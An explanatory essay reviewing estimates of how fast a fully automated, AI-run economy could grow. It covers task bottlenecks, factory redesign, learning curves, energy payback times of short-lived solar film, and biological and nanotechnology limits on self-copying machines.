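In the January simulations, growth is slow even if no task stays manual forever. Jones and Tonetti ran one version in which machines eventually do every task, another in which they never do the last 3%, and one in between. Output was almost identical in all three for 75 years. Growth is slow in those decades because it takes time to automate the tasks that machines can eventually do.

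Binder's calculations start with full automation, but historically machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, it would take 35 years to automate half of today's human tasks and 150 years to automate all but 5%. Even at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, automating all but 5% would take about 70 years.

### Removing the last manual tasks

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, argues that partial automation could still cause a surge in growth if it happened within about ten years. It adds that when weak links are severe, automating the last few tasks raises output the most. But if 25% of tasks stayed manual and tasks were poor substitutes for one another, growth might never reach 30% a year, the review's threshold for explosive growth.

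The formula for the ceiling gives similar results. If 25% of tasks stay manual and other tasks can't substitute for them, output could rise fourfold, or about 15% a year over ten years. If only 5% stay manual, it could rise 20-fold, or about 35% a year over the same period. Output could therefore grow very fast for a decade with a small share of tasks still manual, while engineers work on automating the rest.

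They would have a strong incentive to do so. If output rose 20-fold with the same number of workers, manual labour that now costs $30 an hour might cost $600. A robot working at 5% of human speed would then save $30 an hour, enough to pay for a $30,000 body in about six weeks of nonstop work. A robot that slow would have to work without supervision to be useful. The best model in the PhAIL tests was about that fast, but it needed help so often that helping it would have used up much of the labour it was supposed to save.

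*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a similar incentive in a model where machines improve by collecting data. In the model, when tasks are complements (an elasticity of substitution of 1 or less), investment favours the tasks with the least data and automation keeps spreading. This supports the idea that shortages attract the effort needed to end them, but we can't infer from it how many years this would take.

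Output would have a permanent ceiling only if machines could never do some essential task. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost. The paper assumes that such tasks can exist, which is hard to believe of most production work, since human bodies already do it. A task that takes 20 years to automate is much more plausible, and it could stop growth for most of that time.

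### Which tasks, and when

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades: caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that growth doesn't depend on all of these tasks, and predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at the ones it does depend on.

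Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. A shortage of nurses or kindergarten teachers would limit GDP, because people want care and education as well as steel, but it wouldn't stop industry from using steel to build more steelworks. Of the five examples, rewiring is most clearly physical work that industry needs, and new factories could avoid some of it by using prefabricated electrical rooms. GDP could therefore grow slowly while the production of machines, electricity or weapons grows very fast.

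The larger disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor interprets Jones's assumptions as putting such robots in the 2040s or later, and says growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor also thinks robot software now mainly needs more computing and data, and that ordinary hardware engineering is the main obstacle. The PhAIL results are evidence against hardware being the main obstacle, because the models did badly even with a standard arm. 2030 looks too early for such robots without a large improvement in software, although a superintelligence might provide one.

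Bayesian Investor argues more convincingly that the elasticity matters much less once the scarce tasks no longer need people. Energy might then limit growth, but machines could build more power stations, whereas they can't produce more human workers.

Past automation may also be a poor guide to what a general-purpose robot would do. Engineers have usually had to design a machine for each task and wait until it was cheaper than labour, but one capable robot could take over many tasks at once. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks in a model by Davidson and colleagues if automation advances fast enough. Automating 95% of today's human tasks within ten years would require machines to take over about 26% of the remaining tasks each year, roughly 13 times the historical rate.

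## Whether better technology would keep shortening the doubling time

Once machines do all the work, further automation can't raise the growth rate. An economy that kept building the same machines in the same way would then grow at a constant rate, so if the first doubling took a year, the tenth would too. Later doublings would be shorter only if robots, factories and power stations became cheaper or quicker to build.

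Some of these savings would need no inventions. Companies designed today's factories to save expensive labour, and could design factories differently once robots made labour cheap. That would raise the growth rate only once. For it to keep rising, technology would have to keep improving.

### Redesigning factories for cheap labour

In the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder estimates how much an automated economy could gain by rearranging production, using only methods that already exist or that industry used in the past. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes today's methods, emergency utilisation and the fastest construction demonstrated so far.

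He is most confident about removing things that companies buy only because they employ people. A mine without human workers doesn't need a canteen, a payroll department or trucks with cabs. Offices provide the largest saving, since the calculation already includes the data centres that would replace office staff. Some of the cuts are rough guesses, such as the 10% he takes off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings for dashboards, toilets and parking. Removing all of this raises growth to 0.88 a year. The full gain depends on full automation, because a site that kept even a few workers would still need some of these things.

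AI could also run every plant nearly as well as the best plants run now. Binder assumes that half of this improvement would save labour and the other half would save labour, materials and machinery equally. Saving labour adds little once robots have made it cheap, so he finds only a modest gain.

A fast-growing economy should also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In a hypothetical example, one warehouse costs $1 million and lasts 30 years, and another costs $700,000 and lasts ten. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable warehouse costs about $83,000 a year in interest and wear, and the cheaper one costs $105,000. But in an economy growing at 0.7 a year, money tied up in a building could earn about 70% a year elsewhere. The durable warehouse then costs about $733,000 a year, and the cheaper one costs $560,000.

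Designers can't save money this way indefinitely, because a foundation has to hold up its building and a power cable has to carry its current. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how much they could save on each kind of equipment. On their own, those savings would raise growth from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year, with about half of the gain coming from buildings. No measurements support Claude's estimates, and Binder is not sure engineers could achieve the savings.

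Finally, factories could use more robot labour and less of other machinery. The robots and computing needed to replace a worker would cost about 8% of the worker's present pay, so a steelworks might do better with many robots and simple equipment than with a few robots and elaborate equipment. In Binder's central case, other capital per unit of output falls by more than half in half of all industries, and the number of robots and computers more than doubles in half of all industries.

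This extrapolates a long way from studies of how companies respond to small changes in wages. Most of the gain would disappear if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, since robot labour would then cost about 80% of a human wage.

### Borrowing methods from older factories

Older factories provide a test of this last idea because they did use more labour and less machinery. Binder used US input-output tables going back to 1947 to calculate how fast the economy of each period could have grown with free labour. That rate has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers mostly improved production by replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. When labour is free, saving it does nothing to speed up growth, so the main effect of these changes is that the extra capital slows growth down.

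He then modelled an automated economy that uses the cheapest method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only the 2017 methods can make robots and computers. He could compare just 97 of the 398 industries, because many products have changed too much and the older tables group some industries differently. Electricity and aluminium are easy to compare by the kilowatt-hour and the tonne, but for most machinery he had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which is less reliable.

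An old method also requires its whole supply chain to date from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. The calculation mostly selects the oldest methods for heavy industrial goods and 1987 methods for machinery.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing that serves only human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
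| All four changes, central assumption about cheaper equipment | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| All four changes, Claude's estimates for equipment | 1.41 | 5.9 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, and nothing that serves only human workers | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The best-supported of the faster rates is 1.12 a year, because it compares goods only in physical units and adds only the change he is surest of. In August 2026, Binder still gave a general audience a longer doubling time of roughly a year.

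The highest rates are much less certain. Binder assumes that factories in 1947 could have raised their output in an emergency by the same proportion as factories in 2017. If the 1947 factories were already running closer to their limits, this assumption makes the 1947 methods look better than they were. The results also depend heavily on wood. Binder allows 90 days to fell and mill existing trees, and assuming a full year would change the growth rates with older methods by 0.15 to 0.45 a year. He also hasn't recalculated how quickly the redesigned economy would use up its ores and fuels.

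The rates could also be too low. The calculation uses each year's methods as a package, although engineers could combine the best methods from several years. Developing countries may use even less capital per unit of output, but Binder could not find detailed enough tables for them.

### How learning could make growth accelerate

Each of these changes would raise the growth rate only once. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar argue that learning could raise it repeatedly. If robots and other actuators became twice as easy to make, their number would grow twice as fast. To estimate how soon this would happen, Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production has to double before costs halve. They found no trustworthy figures for robots, so they used figures from other industries. The last column of the table converts these figures into learning rates.

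| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

The first four rows come from Nagy and colleagues (2013). The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who measured total research spending instead of production. Davidson and Hadshar assume that research would double each time the number of robots doubled. The investment firm ARK Invest does not provide the data behind its robot figure.

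Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. This range seems a little optimistic, since the slowest chemical, energy and agricultural industries needed ten doublings.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and the doubling time halves after every two doublings. The doublings then take 12, 12, 6, 6, 3 and 3 months, and so on. Each pair takes half as long as the pair before it, so the total is

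24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months.

Output would grow 64-fold in the first 42 months and become infinite after 48. Infinite output is impossible, so doubling times must stop shrinking at some physical minimum. A minimum of one month would not slow the first eight doublings, which would take 45 months and increase output 256-fold.

The result depends heavily on how many doublings it takes to halve the doubling time:

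| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time for the first ten doublings | Time until the formula gives infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 3.9 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Never halves | 10 years | never |

Real learning would be gradual. If it takes *n* doublings to double the growth rate, then a stock of capital *K* that starts at *K*<sub>0</sub> and grows at an initial rate *g*<sub>0</sub> would grow at the rate

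*g* = *g*<sub>0</sub> × (*K* / *K*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

and would become infinite after *n* / *g*<sub>0</sub> years. For *n* = 2 and an initial doubling time of one year, this takes 2.9 years instead of 4, because improvements start to help immediately.

These calculations assume that halving the cost of capital goods doubles their growth rate, which isn't true if buildings take just as long to finish. With an average construction lag of six months, halving the required capital three times would shorten the doubling time from 14 months to a little under 4. Without any lag, the doubling time would fall from 10 months to 1.3. Construction would have to become faster as well as cheaper for growth to accelerate as much as Davidson and Hadshar suggest.

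Learning curves also measure total cost, and much of the past saving came from using less labour. American factories became far more productive after 1947, yet Binder calculates that they became slower at reproducing themselves. An economy with cheap robots would have a strong reason to use less capital instead, but we can't tell from these curves how quickly it would manage that.

Costs in large, old industries would also fall slowly at first, because learning depends on cumulative production. If steel output had always grown by 3% a year, all the steel ever made would equal about 33 years of current output. If output then began doubling every year, it would double more than four times before cumulative production doubled once. Humanoid robots would get cheaper much sooner because factories have made so few of them, but cheaper machinery and buildings would speed up growth more.

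### Whether superintelligence would learn more from each unit

All of these learning curves reflect how fast people learn, and a superintelligence might learn faster. A commenter on the Forethought note argued that a superintelligence would need fewer doublings of production to halve costs, because it could learn with fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. A co-author of the note replied that this would cause a single jump and leave the curve otherwise unchanged. For instance, if a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, it might reach a one-month doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion.

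At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%. Learning ten times as much from every unit, past and future, is equivalent to about 3.3 extra doublings, so costs fall once by a little over half and then continue to fall by 20% per doubling. On the reader's view, each doubling might instead cut costs by 36%, as much as two doublings do now.

| Doublings of production | Human learning | One-time jump | Steeper curve |
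|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| 3 | 51 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

After three doublings, the two views give almost the same cost, but by the tenth, the steeper curve gives less than a quarter of the cost that the other does. The jump would take some time unless the superintelligence could also learn more from old records and existing machines.

The author's main argument against a steeper curve was that it would require the superintelligence's advantage over people to keep growing. The superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people from each early robot, but it would eventually have to learn more than a thousand times as much, and it isn't clear why it would. The reader answered that the advantage grows this way when people stop making progress but a better method keeps improving. For example, modern engineers can calculate the strength of a rope bridge and build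 it correctly the first time, whereas an ancient society might have needed a thousand failures. Similarly, the price of firewood may have stayed about the same for most of human history, however much people gathered, until machines could cut down trees.

By the end, the two were closer to agreement. The author accepted that people might reach a plateau that a superintelligence could pass, and that the advantage might be as large as 10,000 to one. If the advantage arrived gradually, it would look like a steeper curve for a long time. At a learning rate of 20%, even an advantage that large would reduce costs about 19-fold, enough to halve the doubling time just over four times, before allowing for construction lags.

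The reader suggested comparing car companies and predicted that better ones would have steeper curves. Neither the reader nor the author had the data, and the author thought that temporary differences between companies would fit both views. A one-time jump is easier to defend because it only requires a superintelligence to be a better learner by some fixed amount. But if better learners can avoid dead ends, the jump could be so large that the shape of the curve wouldn't matter for the first several doublings.

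### What could slow improvement down

Physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In an economy that doubled every three months, output would grow about fivefold during a single seven-month test of how bearings wear. Engineers would need the results before they could improve the design again. Tests could be shorter for equipment designed to last only a year. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that some technologies may need new physical infrastructure for experiments, so progress in them might not speed up until industry had begun to expand.

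Ideas may also get harder to find. Davidson and Hadshar use an estimate for the whole economy from Bloom and colleagues, under which total research must double three times, to eight times its starting amount, to make production twice as efficient. Doubling efficiency again would require 64 times the starting amount. Superintelligent researchers could quickly do a great deal of extra thinking, which might be enough for the first few improvements before industry had grown much. After that, research would have to keep expanding very fast.

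Computer chips improved much faster than anything else in the table, but Davidson and Hadshar call them an outlier. Heavy industry has improved more slowly. The best iron and aluminium plants have barely become more energy-efficient in decades, and producers still make titanium by the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. An automated economy would rely heavily on metals, so its technology may improve more slowly than the average across all industries.

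Progress has also been slow in calendar time. If machines kept improving at about 4% a year, in line with Jones and Tonetti's estimates, they would take about 17 years to become twice as productive. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 100,000-fold in that time, so its growth rate would be almost constant over the first few doublings. Faster acceleration is plausible only if progress depends on the amount of production and research rather than the passage of time. Learning curves give some support to this, but in most industries production grew steadily over the years that technology improved, which makes it hard to separate the effect of production from the effect of time.

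### Research that pays for more research

Better technology can also help produce the next improvement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two ways this could happen. Progress in one field can help researchers in another, as when better chips let AI do more research on software. Progress also raises output, some of which can fund more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

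A simplified example shows what "strong enough" means. Suppose that doubling the quality of machines requires three doublings of research, and that machines twice as good can do twice as much research. Each improvement then supplies only one of the three doublings that the next one needs. Unless progress in other fields or higher spending supplies the other two, each improvement will take longer than the last.

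In their simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. They call the simulation simple, and they base it on recent trends in AI, where progress has been unusually fast, so it is much better evidence that AI software could improve rapidly than that steelworks could.

Forethought's earlier piece *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the odds that different kinds of feedback in AI development could sustain accelerating progress. It puts the chance at about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Forethought thus thinks the slower, more physical kinds of feedback are the most likely to keep going. These odds are not independent support for the simulation, because they draw on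 mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the simulation's four authors.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the condition holds for the economy as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves this measurement for future work, along with separate models of software, hardware and data research. It also leaves open how much research would yield in an economy that was not growing at a steady rate, as after a sudden jump in growth.

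Self-copying machines would make acceleration easier to sustain. Their output would keep doubling even if technology stopped improving, so the economy could keep doubling its research too, without needing each improvement to provide the resources for the next. The growth rate would then rise even if new ideas were very hard to find, as long as improvements remained possible, but it might rise too slowly to matter. If each halving of the doubling time took ten doublings of research, the economy would be about a thousand times its original size by the first halving.

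## How fast physical limits would let machines multiply

Even the best technology couldn't shorten the doubling time indefinitely, because every machine takes energy to make. An economy that doubles in size has to roughly double its power supply, and building the new solar panels or power stations uses some of the energy that the existing ones produce.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as its makers used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. If the panels' entire output went into making more panels, each one would provide enough energy for a tenth of a new panel every day, so the number of panels could grow by at most 0.1 a day. In general,

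*g* ≤ 1 / (energy payback time).

At a growth rate of 0.1 a day, the number of panels doubles in about seven days. This is less than the ten days one panel takes to generate the energy needed to make another, because each new panel immediately starts generating energy to make more.

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note thought this limit would rule out very fast growth. The reader cited a review that found energy payback times of one to four years for different types of solar panel, and a study that found about half a year for a wind turbine in Brazil. The reader concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and probably several years if it also had to build batteries to keep aluminium smelters and chip plants running in cloudy weather. The one-year minimum is slightly too long, because a payback time of one year allows doubling in a little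 over eight months. But with a payback time of four years, doubling would take almost three years.

Another commenter replied that these figures describe today's panels, and that no law of physics rules out a payback time of a day or two. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double about that quickly. The first reader mostly agreed, but pointed out that panels can't become much more efficient. Most of the savings would therefore have to come from using less material, and the panels would still need to be strong enough to survive windstorms.

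### Growth with today's panels

Binder examines this limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. He begins with a fully automated economy that uses present technology, runs at emergency utilisation and has nothing that serves only human workers. For each industry, he calculates how long it would take to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, including what its suppliers use. A steelworks, for example, needs steel for its own building and for the machines inside it.

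| | Present energy sources | All energy from today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, electricity generation | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Payback time, machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Maximum growth rate of the economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
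| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

The economy grows more slowly than any single industry's payback time would allow, because each industry also needs the others' products. With present energy sources, no single industry limits growth much more than the rest. With solar panels, electricity generation alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and including the other industries lowers this only to 0.48. The reader's objection is therefore right about an economy that had to rely on today's panels.

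The rate of 1.15 is higher than the 0.88 that Binder found for a similar economy in the third part of his series, presumably because the higher figure leaves out construction lags. An average lag of six months would lengthen the solar economy's doubling time from 17 months to about 21.

An economy could grow faster by burning fossil fuels, though this would damage the climate. But even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

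### A solar system designed to copy itself

Engineers could shorten the payback time of solar power by making the panels more efficient, using less energy to make each kilogram of material, or using less material.

Binder assumes solar panels that convert 25% of sunlight into electricity. More efficient panels could at most roughly double that, since the theoretical maximum for a cell with two light-absorbing layers is about 46%. The energy needed to turn ore into metal could fall by at most about half, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, known as the Gibbs free energy. But panels could become a hundred times lighter, because most of their weight is there to make them last for decades.

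Binder therefore designs every part to last one year. His solar panel is a plastic film, like the sheets farmers lay over soil, which machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. The film and staples weigh about 100 grams per square metre, compared with around 10 kg for today's glass-covered panels. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ. In a sunny place, it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in about 28 hours.

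A useful power system also needs cables, converters and a way to supply electricity at night. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron compounds into metallic iron and release it when the iron reacts with air. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material. The table shows the payback time for a system that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 km.

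| Part of the system | Energy to build, MJ per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

Most of the energy used to build the system goes into transmission. A 1,000 km line needs about 2.9 kg of aluminium and 13 kg of steel towers for every kilowatt it carries. The payback time would fall to 4.3 days if factories stood next to the panels, and rise to 28 days if they were 3,000 km away. Batteries save energy on long routes because a line without them has to carry the midday peak and carries nothing at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much conductor for the same average power.

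If every manufacturing process reached its thermodynamic minimum, the payback time for the 1,000 km system would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days. No real process could reach that minimum, so better chemistry would help much less than the switch to thin, short-lived equipment.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days include the energy for materials and assembly but not the energy for building the smelters and factories. When growth is fast, most smelters are new, so each tonne of metal has to account for more of the energy used to build its smelter, just as each robot has to account for more of its factory's cost.

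Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before its products embody as much energy as the plant itself. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and the aluminium it makes in that year embodies about 62 million MJ, so its breakeven time is about 16 days.

At a growth rate of *g* per day, the average age of equipment is 1/*g* days, so the energy used to build a plant adds its breakeven time multiplied by *g* to each unit of direct energy. Aluminium accounts for 3.0 of the 10.4 days, so its smelting cells add about 3.0 × 16 × *g*, or 48*g* days. The same calculation for all 36 processes gives a total of 154*g* days. Growth can't exceed one divided by the full payback time, so

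*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1.

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The full payback time is then about 19 days, of which the factories add a little over eight. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

These results depend on some very optimistic inputs. Binder had Claude work out the lightest plant that could do each job and how quickly robots could build it. In these estimates, most plants take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest furnaces take up to five because heating them too fast would crack their linings. Nobody builds smelters anywhere near that quickly now. Binder also assumes at first that the whole supply chain is in one place. If every transfer of materials took 12 days, the shortest doubling time would still be about a month or less for every design he considers.

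The main result doesn't depend on these numbers being accurate. The table shows how the doubling time changes with less favourable assumptions. Binder calculated the second row, and the rows below it come from his equation.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Binder's design, with lags | 16 days |
| Factories as heavy as today's, no lags | 32 days |
| Every factory takes six months to build | about 33 days |
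| Every part takes ten times as much energy, no lags | about 81 days |
| Ten times as much energy and six months per factory | about 90 days |

Even the last case is faster than the four to eight months that Binder estimates for an economy with redesigned factories. If anything like this power system worked, an energy shortage would not stop the economy from doubling every year. But a country would first need factories to make the film and batteries, so building the first panels would still take time.

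### What the design leaves out

The equation covers a power system and the plants that supply it. It counts the energy in those plants but not the factories that make their equipment, so it gives a minimum doubling time for energy supply but is of little use for estimating how fast the whole economy could grow. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. A minimum production time is much harder to calculate for a chip than for a sheet of plastic, because it depends so much on the number of steps and the precision of each.

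Some of the technology is also unproven. Perovskite cells with two absorbing layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but Binder expects 22–25% from complete panels and assumes 25%, the top of that range. Moisture damages perovskites, and no one has shown that a film this thin would survive a year of wind, hail and dust. The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%, which would make little difference.

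Fragile panels are less of a problem if growth is fast. When the number of panels doubles every 16 days, only about 2% of them are more than three months old, so it would hardly matter if they all failed at that age. If the economy grew more slowly, a larger share of new panels would be replacements. But even replacing the whole 1,000 km system every year would take only about 3% of its output, plus the energy for the factories. A storm that destroyed half of the panels would set the system back by one doubling.

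After about two doublings of the world's power supply, the design would also need more caesium and iodine than today's known reserves contain. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design perovskites without caesium.

Nuclear fission is an alternative to solar power. Binder finds that, at the physical limit, a reactor could also need only days or weeks to generate the energy used to make it, but reactors are large and take a long time to build. Both commenters on the Forethought note hoped that a superintelligence would make fusion practical. A fusion plant would probably also take a long time to build, and nobody can calculate its energy payback time without knowing its design.

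### Living things as evidence

Organisms have copied themselves for billions of years, and many do it much faster than any proposed factory.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it grows on |
|---|---|---|
| The bacterium *E. coli* | about 20 minutes | sugars and other ready-made food |
| Fastest single-celled algae and cyanobacteria | about 2 hours | sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
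| Fruit flies | 1–3 days | ready-made food |
| Duckweed | 1.3–4.5 days | sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Rats | about 6 weeks | ready-made food |

Small organisms have an advantage because they have more surface relative to their weight. A cube with sides of length *L* has a surface of 6*L*² and a volume of *L*³, so a cube one-tenth as wide has ten times as much surface per gram. An organism scaled down this way can take in food and get rid of heat ten times as fast relative to its weight. Small moving parts also travel shorter distances, so an arm a thousandth as long, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement in a thousandth of the time.

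These advantages shrink when small things pile up. A commenter on the Forethought note, lorentz manifold, pointed out that a thick heap of tiny machines sheds heat no better than one large machine of the same shape. Sunlight imposes a similar limit. In a sunny place, a plant that stores 5% of the light gains about 0.9 MJ per square metre a day, enough to make about 50 grams of dry plant matter. A floating mat containing 50 grams per square metre could double in a day, but a mat ten times as heavy would need ten days. Duckweed multiplies quickly because it spreads very little material over a large area, and Binder's film quickly recovers the energy used to make it for much the same reason.

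lorentz manifold also argued that biology makes fast copying look too easy. An animal eats food that already contains most of the molecules it needs, as if a factory could pick up finished parts left behind by an earlier civilisation. The commenter estimated that growing on such food takes about 1 MJ per kilogram, while making industrial equipment from raw materials takes about 100. That equipment typically handles 1–10 watts per kilogram, which the commenter said would give a doubling time of several months to a year. Dividing one figure by the other actually gives a payback time of about four months to three years.

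One of the note's authors replied that duckweed makes its own food and still doubles in days. lorentz manifold answered that duckweed gets its carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from air and water, and doesn't have to crush and smelt rock. It is also a very simple plant, with almost no stem or roots to maintain. These differences are good reasons not to expect a steelworks to multiply as fast as duckweed. But they don't rule out a solar film that does, because the film would be mostly plastic, which is also made from common elements.

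Davidson and Hadshar used fruit flies and rats as a guide because these animals have brains, and so might be able to follow complicated instructions. They suggested days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader asked why evolution would have found the fastest possible design, since nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for a vehicle. Forethought's author agreed that this was not a true upper bound. The real limit might be higher if engineers can outdo evolution, or lower if nothing that reproduces as fast as a fruit fly could rebuild an industrial economy.

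Living things show that matter can copy itself within hours, but they copy only themselves, and an industrial economy needs machines that can make thousands of other things. Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity for industry, move energy over long distances or maintain a large, stable structure. No organism can smelt steel, because proteins and DNA break down at a small fraction of a furnace's temperature.

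### Robots made from insects

One commenter on the Forethought note proposed having an AI design insects that multiply as fast as fruit flies, then merge and reshape themselves into large biological robots, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. A thousand insects weighing a milligram each would need 50 doublings to reach the mass of 10 billion robots weighing 100 kg each. At two days per doubling, this would take 100 days.

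The arithmetic is right, but the last doubling would add 500 million tonnes of insects in two days, and the world's farms harvest only about 16 million tonnes of grain in that time. Insects that double quickly in a jar of food can't keep doing so once they outgrow their food supply.

The note also raises other doubts. Metamorphosis changes one animal, and there seems to be no example of it joining millions of animals into one. Larger and more complicated organisms also tend to reproduce more slowly. Another commenter pointed out that an insect or plant that evolved to stop making useful products could put more energy into reproducing and would soon outnumber the rest. If designers prevented their creatures from evolving, pests and diseases could still evolve to attack them. A superintelligence might solve these problems, but the speed of natural reproduction isn't evidence that it could.

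### Nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed combining the speed of small organisms with the strength and versatility of machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by guiding chemical reactions. His *Nanosystems* (1992) described a more detailed version, in which tiny arms and conveyor belts would bring reactive molecules together at exactly the right place, building stiff, diamond-like parts a few atoms at a time. Larger machines would then join these parts into finished products. The book sketches a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram that could make a kilogram of products in an hour.

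Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would have to hold every nearby atom to control a reaction, and there isn't room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also stick to the atoms they needed to release. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, already guide reactions without such fingers.

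In 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water, and that biology has never used them to make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and position molecules mechanically, so the limits of enzymes didn't apply.

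Smalley's argument about fingers was weak because he was attacking a design Drexler hadn't proposed, but his later question was better. Cells prove that molecular machines can build complicated things in water, but they are only weak evidence for machines that build diamond in a vacuum. Drexler had calculations for the dry version but no working example. Other critics, including the physicist Richard Jones, pointed out that heat makes very small parts shake constantly and clean surfaces tend to rearrange themselves or stick together. Drexler chose stiff materials partly to reduce the shaking. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems.

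Researchers have since achieved some of the simplest steps, such as moving single atoms with the tip of a microscope, folding DNA into chosen shapes, and building molecules that carry out short sequences of reactions. In 2013, a group led by the chemist David Leigh reported a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds many every second. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, or a nanomachine that can make another from simple chemicals. A superintelligence could make progress much faster through better simulation and design, but we can't tell from present experiments whether it would need weeks or decades.

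Energy would limit how fast even perfect nanomachines could multiply. Making diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 MJ per kilogram, whatever the method. A one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would therefore need over 9 kilowatts, the average output of about 230 square metres of Binder's solar film. Each copy would need its own 23 kg of film, so doubling the whole system would take much longer than an hour. Drexler's desktop factory avoids this by using energy-rich chemicals as its raw materials, but a growing system would eventually have to make those too.

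Binder makes a similar point about storage and transmission. Nanotechnology can't change the strength of chemical bonds or make aluminium conduct much better, so a system that stored its power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double. If the machines did all their work beside the panels, he thinks energy supply might double in several days.

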